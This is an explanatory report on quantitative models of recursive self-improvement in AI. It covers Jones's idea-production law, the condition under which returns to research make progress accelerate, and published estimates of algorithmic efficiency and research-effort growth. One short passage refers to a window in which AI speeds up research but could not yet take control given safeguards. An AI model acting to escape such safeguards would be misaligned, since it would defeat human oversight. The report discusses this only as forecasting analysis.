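# Recursive self-improvement models of AI progress and their sensitivity to parameters

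## What does a model of recursive self-improvement contain?

Recursive self-improvement happens when artificial intelligence (AI) systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A model of it is a small set of equations relating the current level of AI technology to the rate at which that level rises. Economists and AI researchers use such models to ask whether AI progress would drive further progress, and if so for how long. The process has already begun in a modest way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists AI systems that found better methods for training neural networks, one that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and others that help write the code of new AI systems.

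### Good's argument and the step it skips

The idea goes back to a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

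Such a machine would be the better designer almost by definition, but the explosion does not follow by definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may not happen if ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something that better machines cannot supply. Some invented numbers show how harder ideas could prevent an explosion even if Good's premises hold. Suppose each machine designs a successor twice as productive as itself, and the first machine takes a year to do it. If every new doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second machine, working twice as fast, needs a year and a half, and the third needs two and a quarter years. Progress slows down even though each machine is better than its predecessor. If every doubling takes only one and a half times as much work, progress speeds up,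 because the second machine needs nine months and the third less than seven.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The word "always" makes this a strong claim, and the models replace the thesis with numbers that researchers might measure.

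### The loop, and what enters it from outside

Cunningham and colleagues build their models around what they call the core feedback loop. Better AI systems add to research effort, which is the combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. More research effort yields better algorithms, meaning better methods for building and running AI systems. These make AI systems more capable, which adds to research effort again. A shorter loop would exist even if people did all the research, because the algorithms already known affect how hard it is to find new ones. Known algorithms can help researchers find new ones, but each discovery also leaves one fewer to make.

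People, chips and data come into the loop from outside. People do the parts of research that AI cannot yet do. A commonly suggested example is "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. Chips supply computing power (compute). Data are the text and other material from which AI systems learn, and researchers disagree about their role in progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and Anson Ho and co-authors, whose results suggest that better algorithms let systems learn more from the same data. If Millidge is right, a loop that improves only the algorithms themselves could soon run short of data.

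The simplest models hold all these outside inputs fixed to test whether the loop could keep going without more of them, though nobody expects them to stay fixed. In practice, more capable AI also brings in revenue that developers can spend on more chips and data, which creates an economic loop around the technical one. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly.

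### Efficiency, compute and elasticity

Most of these models describe the growth of algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the compute, A has doubled. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, as measured by error in predicting text. That is between nine and ten doublings of A, or one about every nine months. They add that a fuller measure would count performance on useful tasks and account for algorithms that help large training runs more than small ones.

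When efficiency, A, doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, but each researcher is no more intelligent than before. Ord therefore thinks "labour explosion" is a more precise name for what many of the recent models describe. He regards their results as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and he notes that a model of that process is still missing. The definition of A also varies. Cunningham and colleagues define it by the compute needed to train a system, while Ord uses the compute needed to run one, and a discovery that halves training compute may not halve running compute.

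Compute has three uses in this research, and the models treat them as separate inputs:

- Training compute goes into the final models, the ones that a company releases or puts to work.
- Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, most of which never reach a final model.
- Inference compute runs models after training, including any that work as AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs and about 90% into experiments. They found no comparable figures for what AI companies spend on inference. The distinction between compute for experiments and compute for inference matters once AI does research. If each AI researcher comes to need half as much compute, a cluster of chips that ran 1,000 of them can run 2,000, but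 the stock of chips for testing their ideas does not grow.

Economists use elasticity to measure how strongly one part of the loop affects another. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay the same. If one per cent more researchers make discoveries come half a per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose that a one per cent rise in A makes AI systems two per cent more capable, on the chosen scale, and that each one per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.3 per cent. A one per cent rise in A then speeds up discovery by 0.6 per cent through this loop. Cunningham and colleagues add the elasticity of the shorter loop to this product, and the sum determines whether progress accelerates. Either number can change, for instance when one input becomes scarce relative to the others.

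### Jones's law of idea production

Several recent models take their central equation from the economist Charles Jones, who was not writing about AI at all. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, took issue with the growth theories of his day, many of which implied that a larger research effort should make an economy grow faster. The record of the industrialised countries did not bear this out. He proposed a modified theory, whose law for the production of ideas Ord writes as

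dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The stock of ideas; in models of AI, algorithmic efficiency |
| dA/dt | The amount by which A rises per unit of time |
| L | The number of researchers at work; in models of AI, often research effort as a whole |
| δ | The productivity of a single researcher, which sets the overall pace |
| λ | The duplication parameter: how much faster research goes when effort at one time is raised |
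| β | The difficulty parameter: how quickly further improvements get harder to find as A rises |

Jones's λ is at most 1. A value below 1 represents what economists call the stepping-on-toes effect, in which people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and lose time to coordination. With λ = 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the pace.

The effect of β, which economists call fishing out, is easier to see after dividing both sides by A. The left side is then the percentage growth rate of A, and the right side is δ L^λ A^(−β). If β = 0, a workforce of fixed size keeps A growing at a constant percentage rate, which is exponential growth. If β is above 0, the growth rate falls as A rises, so the same workforce produces slower than exponential growth. With β = 1, for example, each doubling of A halves the growth rate.

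Steady growth then requires ever more researchers. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the workforce has to quadruple each time A doubles to keep the growth rate constant. In Jones's theory, a growing population supplies the extra people, which is why his long-run growth rate depends on population growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite later evidence that fits this pattern, from work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required continual increases in research effort.

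If AI systems do all the research, Ord writes, the research workforce L is the compute devoted to the work multiplied by A. An improvement in A then enlarges the workforce immediately, with no wait for new people to be born and educated. Whether progress accelerates or slows depends on whether this workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

The law may not apply as neatly to AI. Modelers usually treat λ and β as constants, and most of the evidence for their values comes from human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that they are constant. They think nobody yet understands well how human and AI researchers differ, or how much additional intelligence helps in research.

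### The first equations

Computer scientists modeled machines that contribute to their own improvement before economists did. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting machines as members. He found that the community would become infinite after 4.62 years, and that two successive tenfold cuts in spending on AI would delay this to 11.11 and then 21.51 years. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that computers improve exponentially if people add to knowledge at a steady pace, but reach infinite speed at a finite date if the computers themselves produce the knowledge. He thought his assumption about the value of knowledge was too optimistic, but the speed still became infinite at a finite date when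 he weakened it.

A quantity that reaches infinity at a finite date is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Solomonoff took the one in his model as a sign that the equations break down before that date. Such models can still be useful. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) suggests that their predictions may matter less than what they show about how much each assumption affects the outcome.

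### Rival meanings of the term

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is older than most of the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, popularised it and may have coined it in 2001. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill distinguish several meanings it has since acquired in a note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply it to any feedback from AI systems to their own improvement. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, applies it only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

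Cunningham quotes a newsletter in which Clark distinguishes this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the AI companies. Ord defines the term as broadly as he can, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, instead distinguishes AI researchers who build a new system from a system that rewrites itself while keeping its memories and goals. That difference may matter a good deal for safety, but it doesn't affect the equations above, which track the level of the technology rather than the identity of any one system.

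The term is imprecise because some of these conditions can hold without the others. A company whose programmers use an AI assistant to improve that same assistant meets the broadest definition, even if its progress is not accelerating. AI could take over every research task and still make slower progress each year if improvements became hard enough to find. Progress could also accelerate while people still did some of the work.

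For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues instead use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In the notation of Jones's law, the percentage growth rate of A rises with A when outside inputs are held fixed. This condition can be checked against growth rates without settling how much of the work people still do. Self-sustaining acceleration does not imply that anything becomes infinite, and it need not last, since the elasticities behind it may fall. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call it a software intelligence explosion when better algorithms alone drive the acceleration on a fixed stock of chips.

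### What the models predict

Given values for its parameters, a model yields a path for A over time. The path shows whether progress accelerates or fades, how fast it goes, and how far. Speed and extent are separate, since a loop might triple the pace of research for a few months and then reach a limit, or accelerate gently through many more doublings of A.

The path also shows how long AI stays within a given range of capability. This matters for safety because there may be a useful period in which AI greatly speeds up research but could not take control on its own, given the safeguards in place. Suppose this range is three doublings of A wide. AI spends a year in it if each doubling takes four months, but only seven months if the first doubling takes four months, the second two and the third one.

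## When does the loop speed itself up, and when does it fade?

In Jones's law, research slows as ideas become harder to find and speeds up as researchers are added. When AI systems do the research, both effects depend on algorithmic efficiency, A, and we can find which is stronger with a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the threshold

When AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C, the workforce is L = CA. Ord substitutes this into Jones's law:

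dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The power of A on the right, 1 + λ − β, is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, A drops out of the right-hand side and the growth rate stays constant. Since β is positive, λ exceeds β exactly when r = λ/β is above 1.

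This condition does not depend on the amount of compute, C. Doubling C multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ at every level of A, but a loop that was fading still fades.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* that r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort when both grow exponentially. If r is 1.2 and effort grows by 10% a year, A grows by 12% a year. In other words, A doubles r times each time cumulative research effort, the total person-years worked so far, doubles.

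Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use this second meaning to explain the threshold without algebra in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* Once cumulative effort has doubled, raising it by another one per cent takes twice as much work as before. If A has also doubled, there are twice as many AI researchers to do that work, so growth continues at the same rate. If A has more than doubled, the work takes less time.

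The hypothetical machines in the previous section fit this account. Tripling the work for each new doubling corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and multiplying it by 1.5 corresponds to an r of about 1.7. Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), uses the same two multiples in a toy model where AI systems write research papers. The tipping point is a multiple of exactly two, because the workforce also doubles each time.

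### Two quantities called r

The symbol r has two meanings in these works. Erdil et al. and Forethought use it for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the two definitions give the same threshold for acceleration.

Away from the threshold, λ/β and the growth exponent differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, λ/β is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. With λ = 1 and β = 1/3, λ/β is 3 and the exponent is about 1.67. Under Jones's assumptions the exponent always stays below 2, whereas λ/β grows without limit as β approaches zero. Someone who used a published estimate of λ/β as the exponent in Ord's equation would therefore predict correctly whether growth speeds up or fades, but would get its speed wrong.

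### Fading, exponential and accelerating growth

When the loop fades, A's percentage growth rate falls, but A itself keeps rising. When r is below 1, A grows roughly as a power of time. In Ord's example, the growth exponent is one half and A grows with the square of time. The power is much higher closer to the threshold. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, A eventually grows with the tenth power of time, which is slower than any exponential in the long run but could look very fast for years.

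Exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. But Forethought suggests that people could keep r close to 1. They might put up barriers when progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

When r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. In this equation, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings happen in a finite period, which is called a singularity. The singularity comes from the equation's particular form, and Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without one.

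### What the threshold changes, and when

Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses this formula to show how much difference it makes to be just above the threshold rather than just below it, with β = 0.5 and the first doubling taking one unit of time. The figures were calculated for this report and do not come from a source.

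| Total gain in A | Time at r = 0.8 | Time at r = 1 | Time at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 13.9 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 41.8 | 20 | 11.2 |
| 30 doublings (about a billionfold) | 97.5 | 30 | 13.1 |
| Without limit | never | never | 14.9 |

The last row shows the largest difference but is probably the least useful, since nobody expects the equation to hold that far. Over the first thousandfold gain, the accelerating loop is less than twice as fast as the fading one. The large differences come later, and they matter only if r stays constant that long.

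This comparison also depends on β. The formula can be written as 2^(β(1−r)), so r determines whether doublings get longer or shorter, and β helps determine how quickly they change. Erdil and colleagues obtained median estimates of β between about 0.65 and 1.29 in four software fields, all above the value used in the table. With β = 1, ten doublings take 20.2 units at r = 0.8 and 5.8 at r = 1.2 (own arithmetic), so the accelerating loop is about three and a half times as fast. But the estimates are very uncertain. For computer vision, the 90% range for β runs from 0.2 to 4.

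Progress fades faster in Forethought's example than in the table. Forethought ignores duplication among researchers, which means setting λ = 1, and assumes that the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the current yearly improvement in leading systems from better software and more hardware combined. With β = 0.5 and the same r, each doubling would take only 11% longer than the last. In Forethought's accelerating example, which corresponds to r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the second to fifth take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

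A value of r below 1 therefore does not rule out rapid progress. In the short run, the pace depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes, which r does not measure.

### Multiplying along loops and adding them up

The equation L = CA describes a very simple loop. A rule from Cunningham and colleagues also covers models with more steps. It multiplies the elasticities along each loop and adds the results. The total is the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by one per cent. The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, so growth accelerates if the total is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

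The rule gives the same threshold for Jones's law. The short loop, in which known algorithms affect the search for new ones, has an elasticity of 1 − β. In the longer loop, a one per cent increase in efficiency provides one per cent more AI labour, which speeds up discovery by λ per cent. The two elasticities add up to the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β.

The rule is most useful when nobody knows the full equations. In the previous section's example, the loop through AI capability had an elasticity of 0.6. If the short loop has an elasticity of 0.5, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If improvements are harder to find and the short loop has an elasticity of only 0.3, the total is 0.9 and progress fades, even though AI helps research just as much. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software, like those of older industries, find the short loop too weak to sustain acceleration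 alone. AI's contribution to research would have to make up the difference.

Loops outside software can help too. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider three loops, in which AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. They give each loop its own r and add the values. Two loops with r of 0.7 and 0.5, for example, would each fade alone but accelerate together. Their sum differs slightly from that of Cunningham and colleagues because each r already accounts for the growing difficulty of research in its own field. The short loop is therefore not a separate term, and the total must still exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

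Erdil and colleagues find a similar condition in a model economy that reinvests its output in capital. Growth accelerates when r plus the elasticity of output to capital is above 1, so r itself can be below 1. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give the general theory in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model many research sectors that raise one another's productivity, and conclude that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

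Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that the loops are not independent, because all of them would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research. They think this makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration at all more plausible.

### Why acceleration can stop

A total above 1 describes the loop only at one moment, because the elasticities can change as A rises. There are several reasons to expect some of them to fall.

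The loop can fade because AI may improve only part of the technology. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that relies on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each uses 50 units of compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one process tenfold, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold cut brings the total only to 50.5, and further cuts can't bring it below 50. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the efficiency of that process equals the process's share of total compute, which has fallen from 50% to 9% and then to 1%. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. It ends unless AI also begins to improve the other process. They think such spurts are likely, since AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than others.

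Some kinds of algorithms also have limited room to improve. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's possible speed, it can at most double in speed. Other kinds have improved by many orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Shortages can weaken the loop too. If experiments need chips or human judgement that AI cannot supply, each addition of AI labour speeds up discovery by less than the one before.

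Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect every accelerating process to stop accelerating eventually, for example near a physical limit, so the whole path looks like an S. The practical question is how much progress comes first. Suppose r is 1.2 for the first ten doublings of A and 0.8 after that, with β at 0.5 throughout and no sudden change in the growth rate. The second ten doublings then take 7.5 units of time, the same as the first ten, and A has risen a millionfold after about 15 units (own arithmetic). With r at 0.8 from the start, the same rise would have taken almost 42 units. A temporary acceleration can matter a great deal because the high growth rate it produces takes time to fall.

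Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ on whether the acceleration must last. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, requires the growth rate to keep rising however high A goes, and distinguishes this from a temporary rise. Cunningham and colleagues consider even a temporary acceleration notable. Two researchers could therefore agree about the next few years of progress but disagree about whether to call them an intelligence explosion. A loop below the threshold today may also pass it later, because elasticities can rise, for instance as AI becomes useful for more of the research.

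### More labour or more intelligence?

Ord objects that such models add labour rather than intelligence. The objection applies to L = CA, because Good's argument relies on machines that are better designers, and the equation has no term for design ability.

Tadepalli sharpens the objection by noting that Jones's law represents the research workforce by a single number, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is no more plausible that enough copies of a weak AI system could do so. His own model requires AI both to become more efficient and to take on a growing share of research tasks.

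Ord replies that the equation may still give a lower bound. This is a good reply if AI can already do every part of the research, as L = CA assumes. It is much weaker before that point, because if a system cannot do some necessary task, a million copies of it cannot do it either. Even after full automation, the bound depends on β staying roughly constant for researchers of fixed ability. If later discoveries require more intelligence rather than more work, the equation could overstate what additional copies would achieve.

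Forethought tries to include intelligence by converting it into labour. A new capability counts as one doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's intellectual output as a doubling of efficiency would. Forethought thinks new capabilities have done more than lower costs to make AI useful, so r is probably higher on this measure than efficiency data alone suggest. But the conversion assumes that enough weaker systems could match any gain in intelligence, which Tadepalli rejects.

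A direct model of intelligence would need a scale for it, and the threshold would depend on the scale the modeler chose. Ord illustrates this with chess programs. Their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line, but the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A program's percentage growth could likewise speed up on one scale and slow down on the other.

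Efficiency avoids this problem because doubling it always lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But it doesn't measure what those researchers could achieve. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would let current designs and training methods succeed at every intellectual task, particularly those with no clear way to judge the quality of an answer.

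## How large are the measured returns to AI research?

Whether a fully automated loop would accelerate depends on whether r, the returns to research, is above 1. Researchers can estimate r before AI does research on its own, because r also describes research by people. Applying the estimate to AI also requires assuming that human researchers, AI researchers and experiments combine into a single measure of effort, so that the source of the effort makes no difference to progress. Cunningham and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

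### Dividing one growth rate by another

On a steady path, A and research effort, L, grow at constant rates, g_A and g_L. Jones's law then gives r in two lines:

g_A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

0 = λ g_L − β g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_L

Taking the logarithm of the first line and differentiating with respect to time gives the second. Its left side is zero because g_A is constant. AI grows so fast that doublings are easier to count than percentages. If A doubles three times while effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

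Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method because it can mislead badly when growth is not steady. For example, if the number of researchers stops growing, discoveries continue at a falling rate, but g_L is zero, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true r. Under Jones's law, the ratio is too high while progress is slowing down and too low while it is speeding up.

The naive ratio was too high for Stockfish, an open-source chess program that Erdil and colleagues studied using data from 2013 to 2024. They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day, and derived efficiency from the program's playing strength. Daily tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, which gives a ratio of 2.4. They then fitted a version of Jones's law to the detailed history, allowing for random fluctuations and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural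 network. This gave an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The naive ratio was almost three times as high and above the threshold of 1 rather than below it, although the fitted estimate is not precise enough to rule out an r of 1.

### Evidence from other software fields

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency growth over the whole period. They measured research effort by using a database of papers to count the different authors who published in each field. They started from a deliberately vague assumption about r, with a 90% range from 0.027 to 37.5, and used the growth figures to narrow it.

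| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

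All four medians are above 1, but the whole range is above 1 only for SAT solvers. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the probability lies above 1. Linear programming shows that r does not measure speed. Its efficiency took over six years to double, but the number of authors grew by only 7 or 8% a year (own arithmetic), so each doubling of effort still produced about one doubling of efficiency.

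These results assume that the number of authors is a good measure of research effort, which can't be tested with only one growth figure per field. A narrower measure can give a very different r. In a young field, the number of people working on the leading projects may grow much faster than the number working on the subject worldwide, because it starts from a lower base. Using the narrower count then gives a lower r for the same progress.

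More data would not necessarily solve the problem. Erdil and colleagues applied their methods to 67 years of data on productivity in the US economy and could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. The number of researchers and productivity rise together so closely that the 67 observations are worth about three for estimating λ and β separately. The ratio of the two parameters is easier to estimate, provided that research effort has some effect.

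### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought starts from these estimates and adds its own rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, so r would be about 4. Forethought advises treating this figure with great caution. It considers computer vision the most relevant of the fields, because the others have less in common with leading AI systems.

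Forethought then raises the raw figures for two reasons. First, the vision data cover only training efficiency, but developers also improve a model after its main training, for instance by fine-tuning it or building software that lets it use tools. These gains multiply those from better training. If they contributed as much growth as better training does, A would double twice as often for the same effort, so Forethought allows for an r up to twice as high. Second, efficiency data do not fully capture new capabilities, for which Forethought allows about another factor of two. Its best guess for r becomes roughly 1 to 4.

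Finally, Forethought lowers this to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stays fixed. Past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, which may account for some of the progress credited to them.

None of these adjustments is a measurement. The one for improvements after training also assumes that the original count of researchers includes the people who made those improvements. If it leaves them out, effort should go up along with A, and r might hardly change. The final range runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold, so the adjustments do little to settle whether r is above it.

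### How fast is efficiency growing?

The standard efficiency estimate for large language models, the systems most likely to automate AI research, comes from Anson Ho and co-authors. They found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. Forethought reports the same result as a halving every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. That interval means efficiency could have been growing by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year (own arithmetic).

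Researchers usually cannot observe algorithmic progress directly. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, they estimate how much AI systems have improved, subtract the part that additional training compute would account for, and attribute the rest to algorithms. The result depends on which gains the performance measure captures. Ho and co-authors concentrated on pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Parker Whitfill and co-authors (2025) counted the whole stack, including what developers do to a model afterwards, and estimated a 3.5-fold improvement a year. Cunningham and colleagues use a whole-stack figure of about tenfold a year from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho published in February 2026. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate, about sixfold, falls between these.

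The wider scope cannot be the only reason for the increase, since the figures of 3.5 and ten both cover the whole stack. Progress may have sped up when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. The data have also become less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024 are uncertain, and any error in them directly affects the estimate of A. Efficiency gains may also be larger for big training runs than for small ones, so one figure may not fit both.

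The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. It fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training compute for their level of capability. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This is catch-up progress, the reduction in compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already achieved.

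Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed in an exchange about the post that three times a year is too low for catch-up progress. But 16 to 60 times a year may be too high. Later models may do well on a benchmark because their developers trained for it, or because its questions had leaked into the training data. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which isn't counted as training compute.

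Even a correct catch-up figure would be a poor numerator for r, which concerns how quickly researchers at the frontier can find new improvements. A follower can copy published methods and may be able to learn from the leader's finished models, so its savings depend on research the leader has already done. Dividing those savings by the follower's own effort would make the returns look far too high.

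*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three other figures that seem to support the lower estimates: Epoch's halving time of eight months, Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of about four times a year, and a result of about three times a year from Hans Gundlach and co-authors. These figures measure different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Gundlach and co-authors start from the falling price of open models and remove the part that cheaper hardware explains, whereas Epoch starts from training compute.

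Prices without that correction fall faster. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. Forethought had earlier cited a halving of the cost of running a language model every 3.6 months, or about a tenfold fall a year. It treated this as an overestimate of software progress because the fall in cost also reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Forethought instead assumed that efficiency doubles about every six months, a fourfold gain a year, which is between the 3.6-month figure and Epoch's eight months.

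### How fast is research effort growing?

The denominator, growth in research effort, has received less attention, though an error in it matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by each input's share of research spending. They reason that a company minimizing its costs will move money between researchers and chips until another dollar buys the same amount of progress from either, so an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. If companies don't spend so carefully, the shares at least reflect what they believe each input is worth.

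The available figures for research labor are company headcounts. Epoch estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025, and Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found the same range for Anthropic and OpenAI between 2022 and 2024. These counts include all employees, so if a company hires salespeople faster than researchers, its headcount overstates the growth of research effort, which makes the estimate of r too low.

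Cunningham and colleagues use the world's stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3 times a year, as a proxy for experiments. This is reasonable if experiments keep a steady share of computing power. Experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and later studies found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

More recent figures point to faster growth at one leading company. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that compute spending was quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These sums cover more than research, so rapid growth in customers could raise them even if experiments grew more slowly. But spending growth also understates growth in the amount of compute, because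 chip prices are falling. Researchers could correct for price changes with a price index for research inputs, but Cunningham and colleagues know of none that fits AI research, where compute prices fall rapidly and wages do not.

The weights are uncertain too. Ben Cottier and co-authors estimated in 2024 that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' pay. For inference, there are only signs of very rapid growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

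Such growth could affect r even if the spending is small. Suppose A and all research inputs other than inference triple each year, so that r is 1. If inference made up only 2% of research spending but grew at the rate OpenAI reported, r would fall to about 0.86 (own arithmetic). The steady-path formula is not reliable during such a sudden change, but the example shows how much r could depend on an input that outsiders cannot see.

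### What the ratio comes to

Cunningham and colleagues assume that A, staff and experimental compute each grow threefold a year. They leave out the recent growth of inference because its share was probably still small when Ho and co-authors measured A. Since the inputs all grow at the same rate, their weights don't affect the result, and since A also grows at that rate, r is 1. They present this as a very rough calibration.

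Ho and Whitfill made a similar calculation in 2025 with figures for OpenAI. Since late 2022, its compute spending had grown by a factor of 3.7 a year and its staff by a factor of 2.3, and they gave compute two thirds of the weight. With A tripling each year, these figures imply an r of about 0.96 (own arithmetic). But when they measured effort by the number of published papers on language models, their central estimate of r and its entire 90% range were above 1. Both calculations apply the same law to the same technology, but they fall on different sides of the threshold because they measure research effort differently.

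The table shows how r varies across the published growth rates. Its figures come from own arithmetic and assume a steady path.

| Yearly growth in A | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples | r if effort quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (pre-training) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3.5 times (whole stack, 2025) | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 times (December 2025) | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 times (whole stack, 2026) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

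At the lower rates of efficiency growth, r can be above or below 1 depending on how fast effort grows, but at six or ten times a year it is above 1 in every column. If the newer estimates of A are right, measured returns are probably well above the threshold, at least while computing power for experiments keeps growing. But if A has sped up because companies recently began to spend much more on research, the newer estimates have to be combined with effort growth from the same years, not with older figures.

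### Progress in algorithms or progress in data?

A includes every improvement that training compute does not explain, so it includes better data, which Beren Millidge considers the main source of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues include in this category both filtering text for pre-training and the substantial sums companies spend on data for later stages of training.

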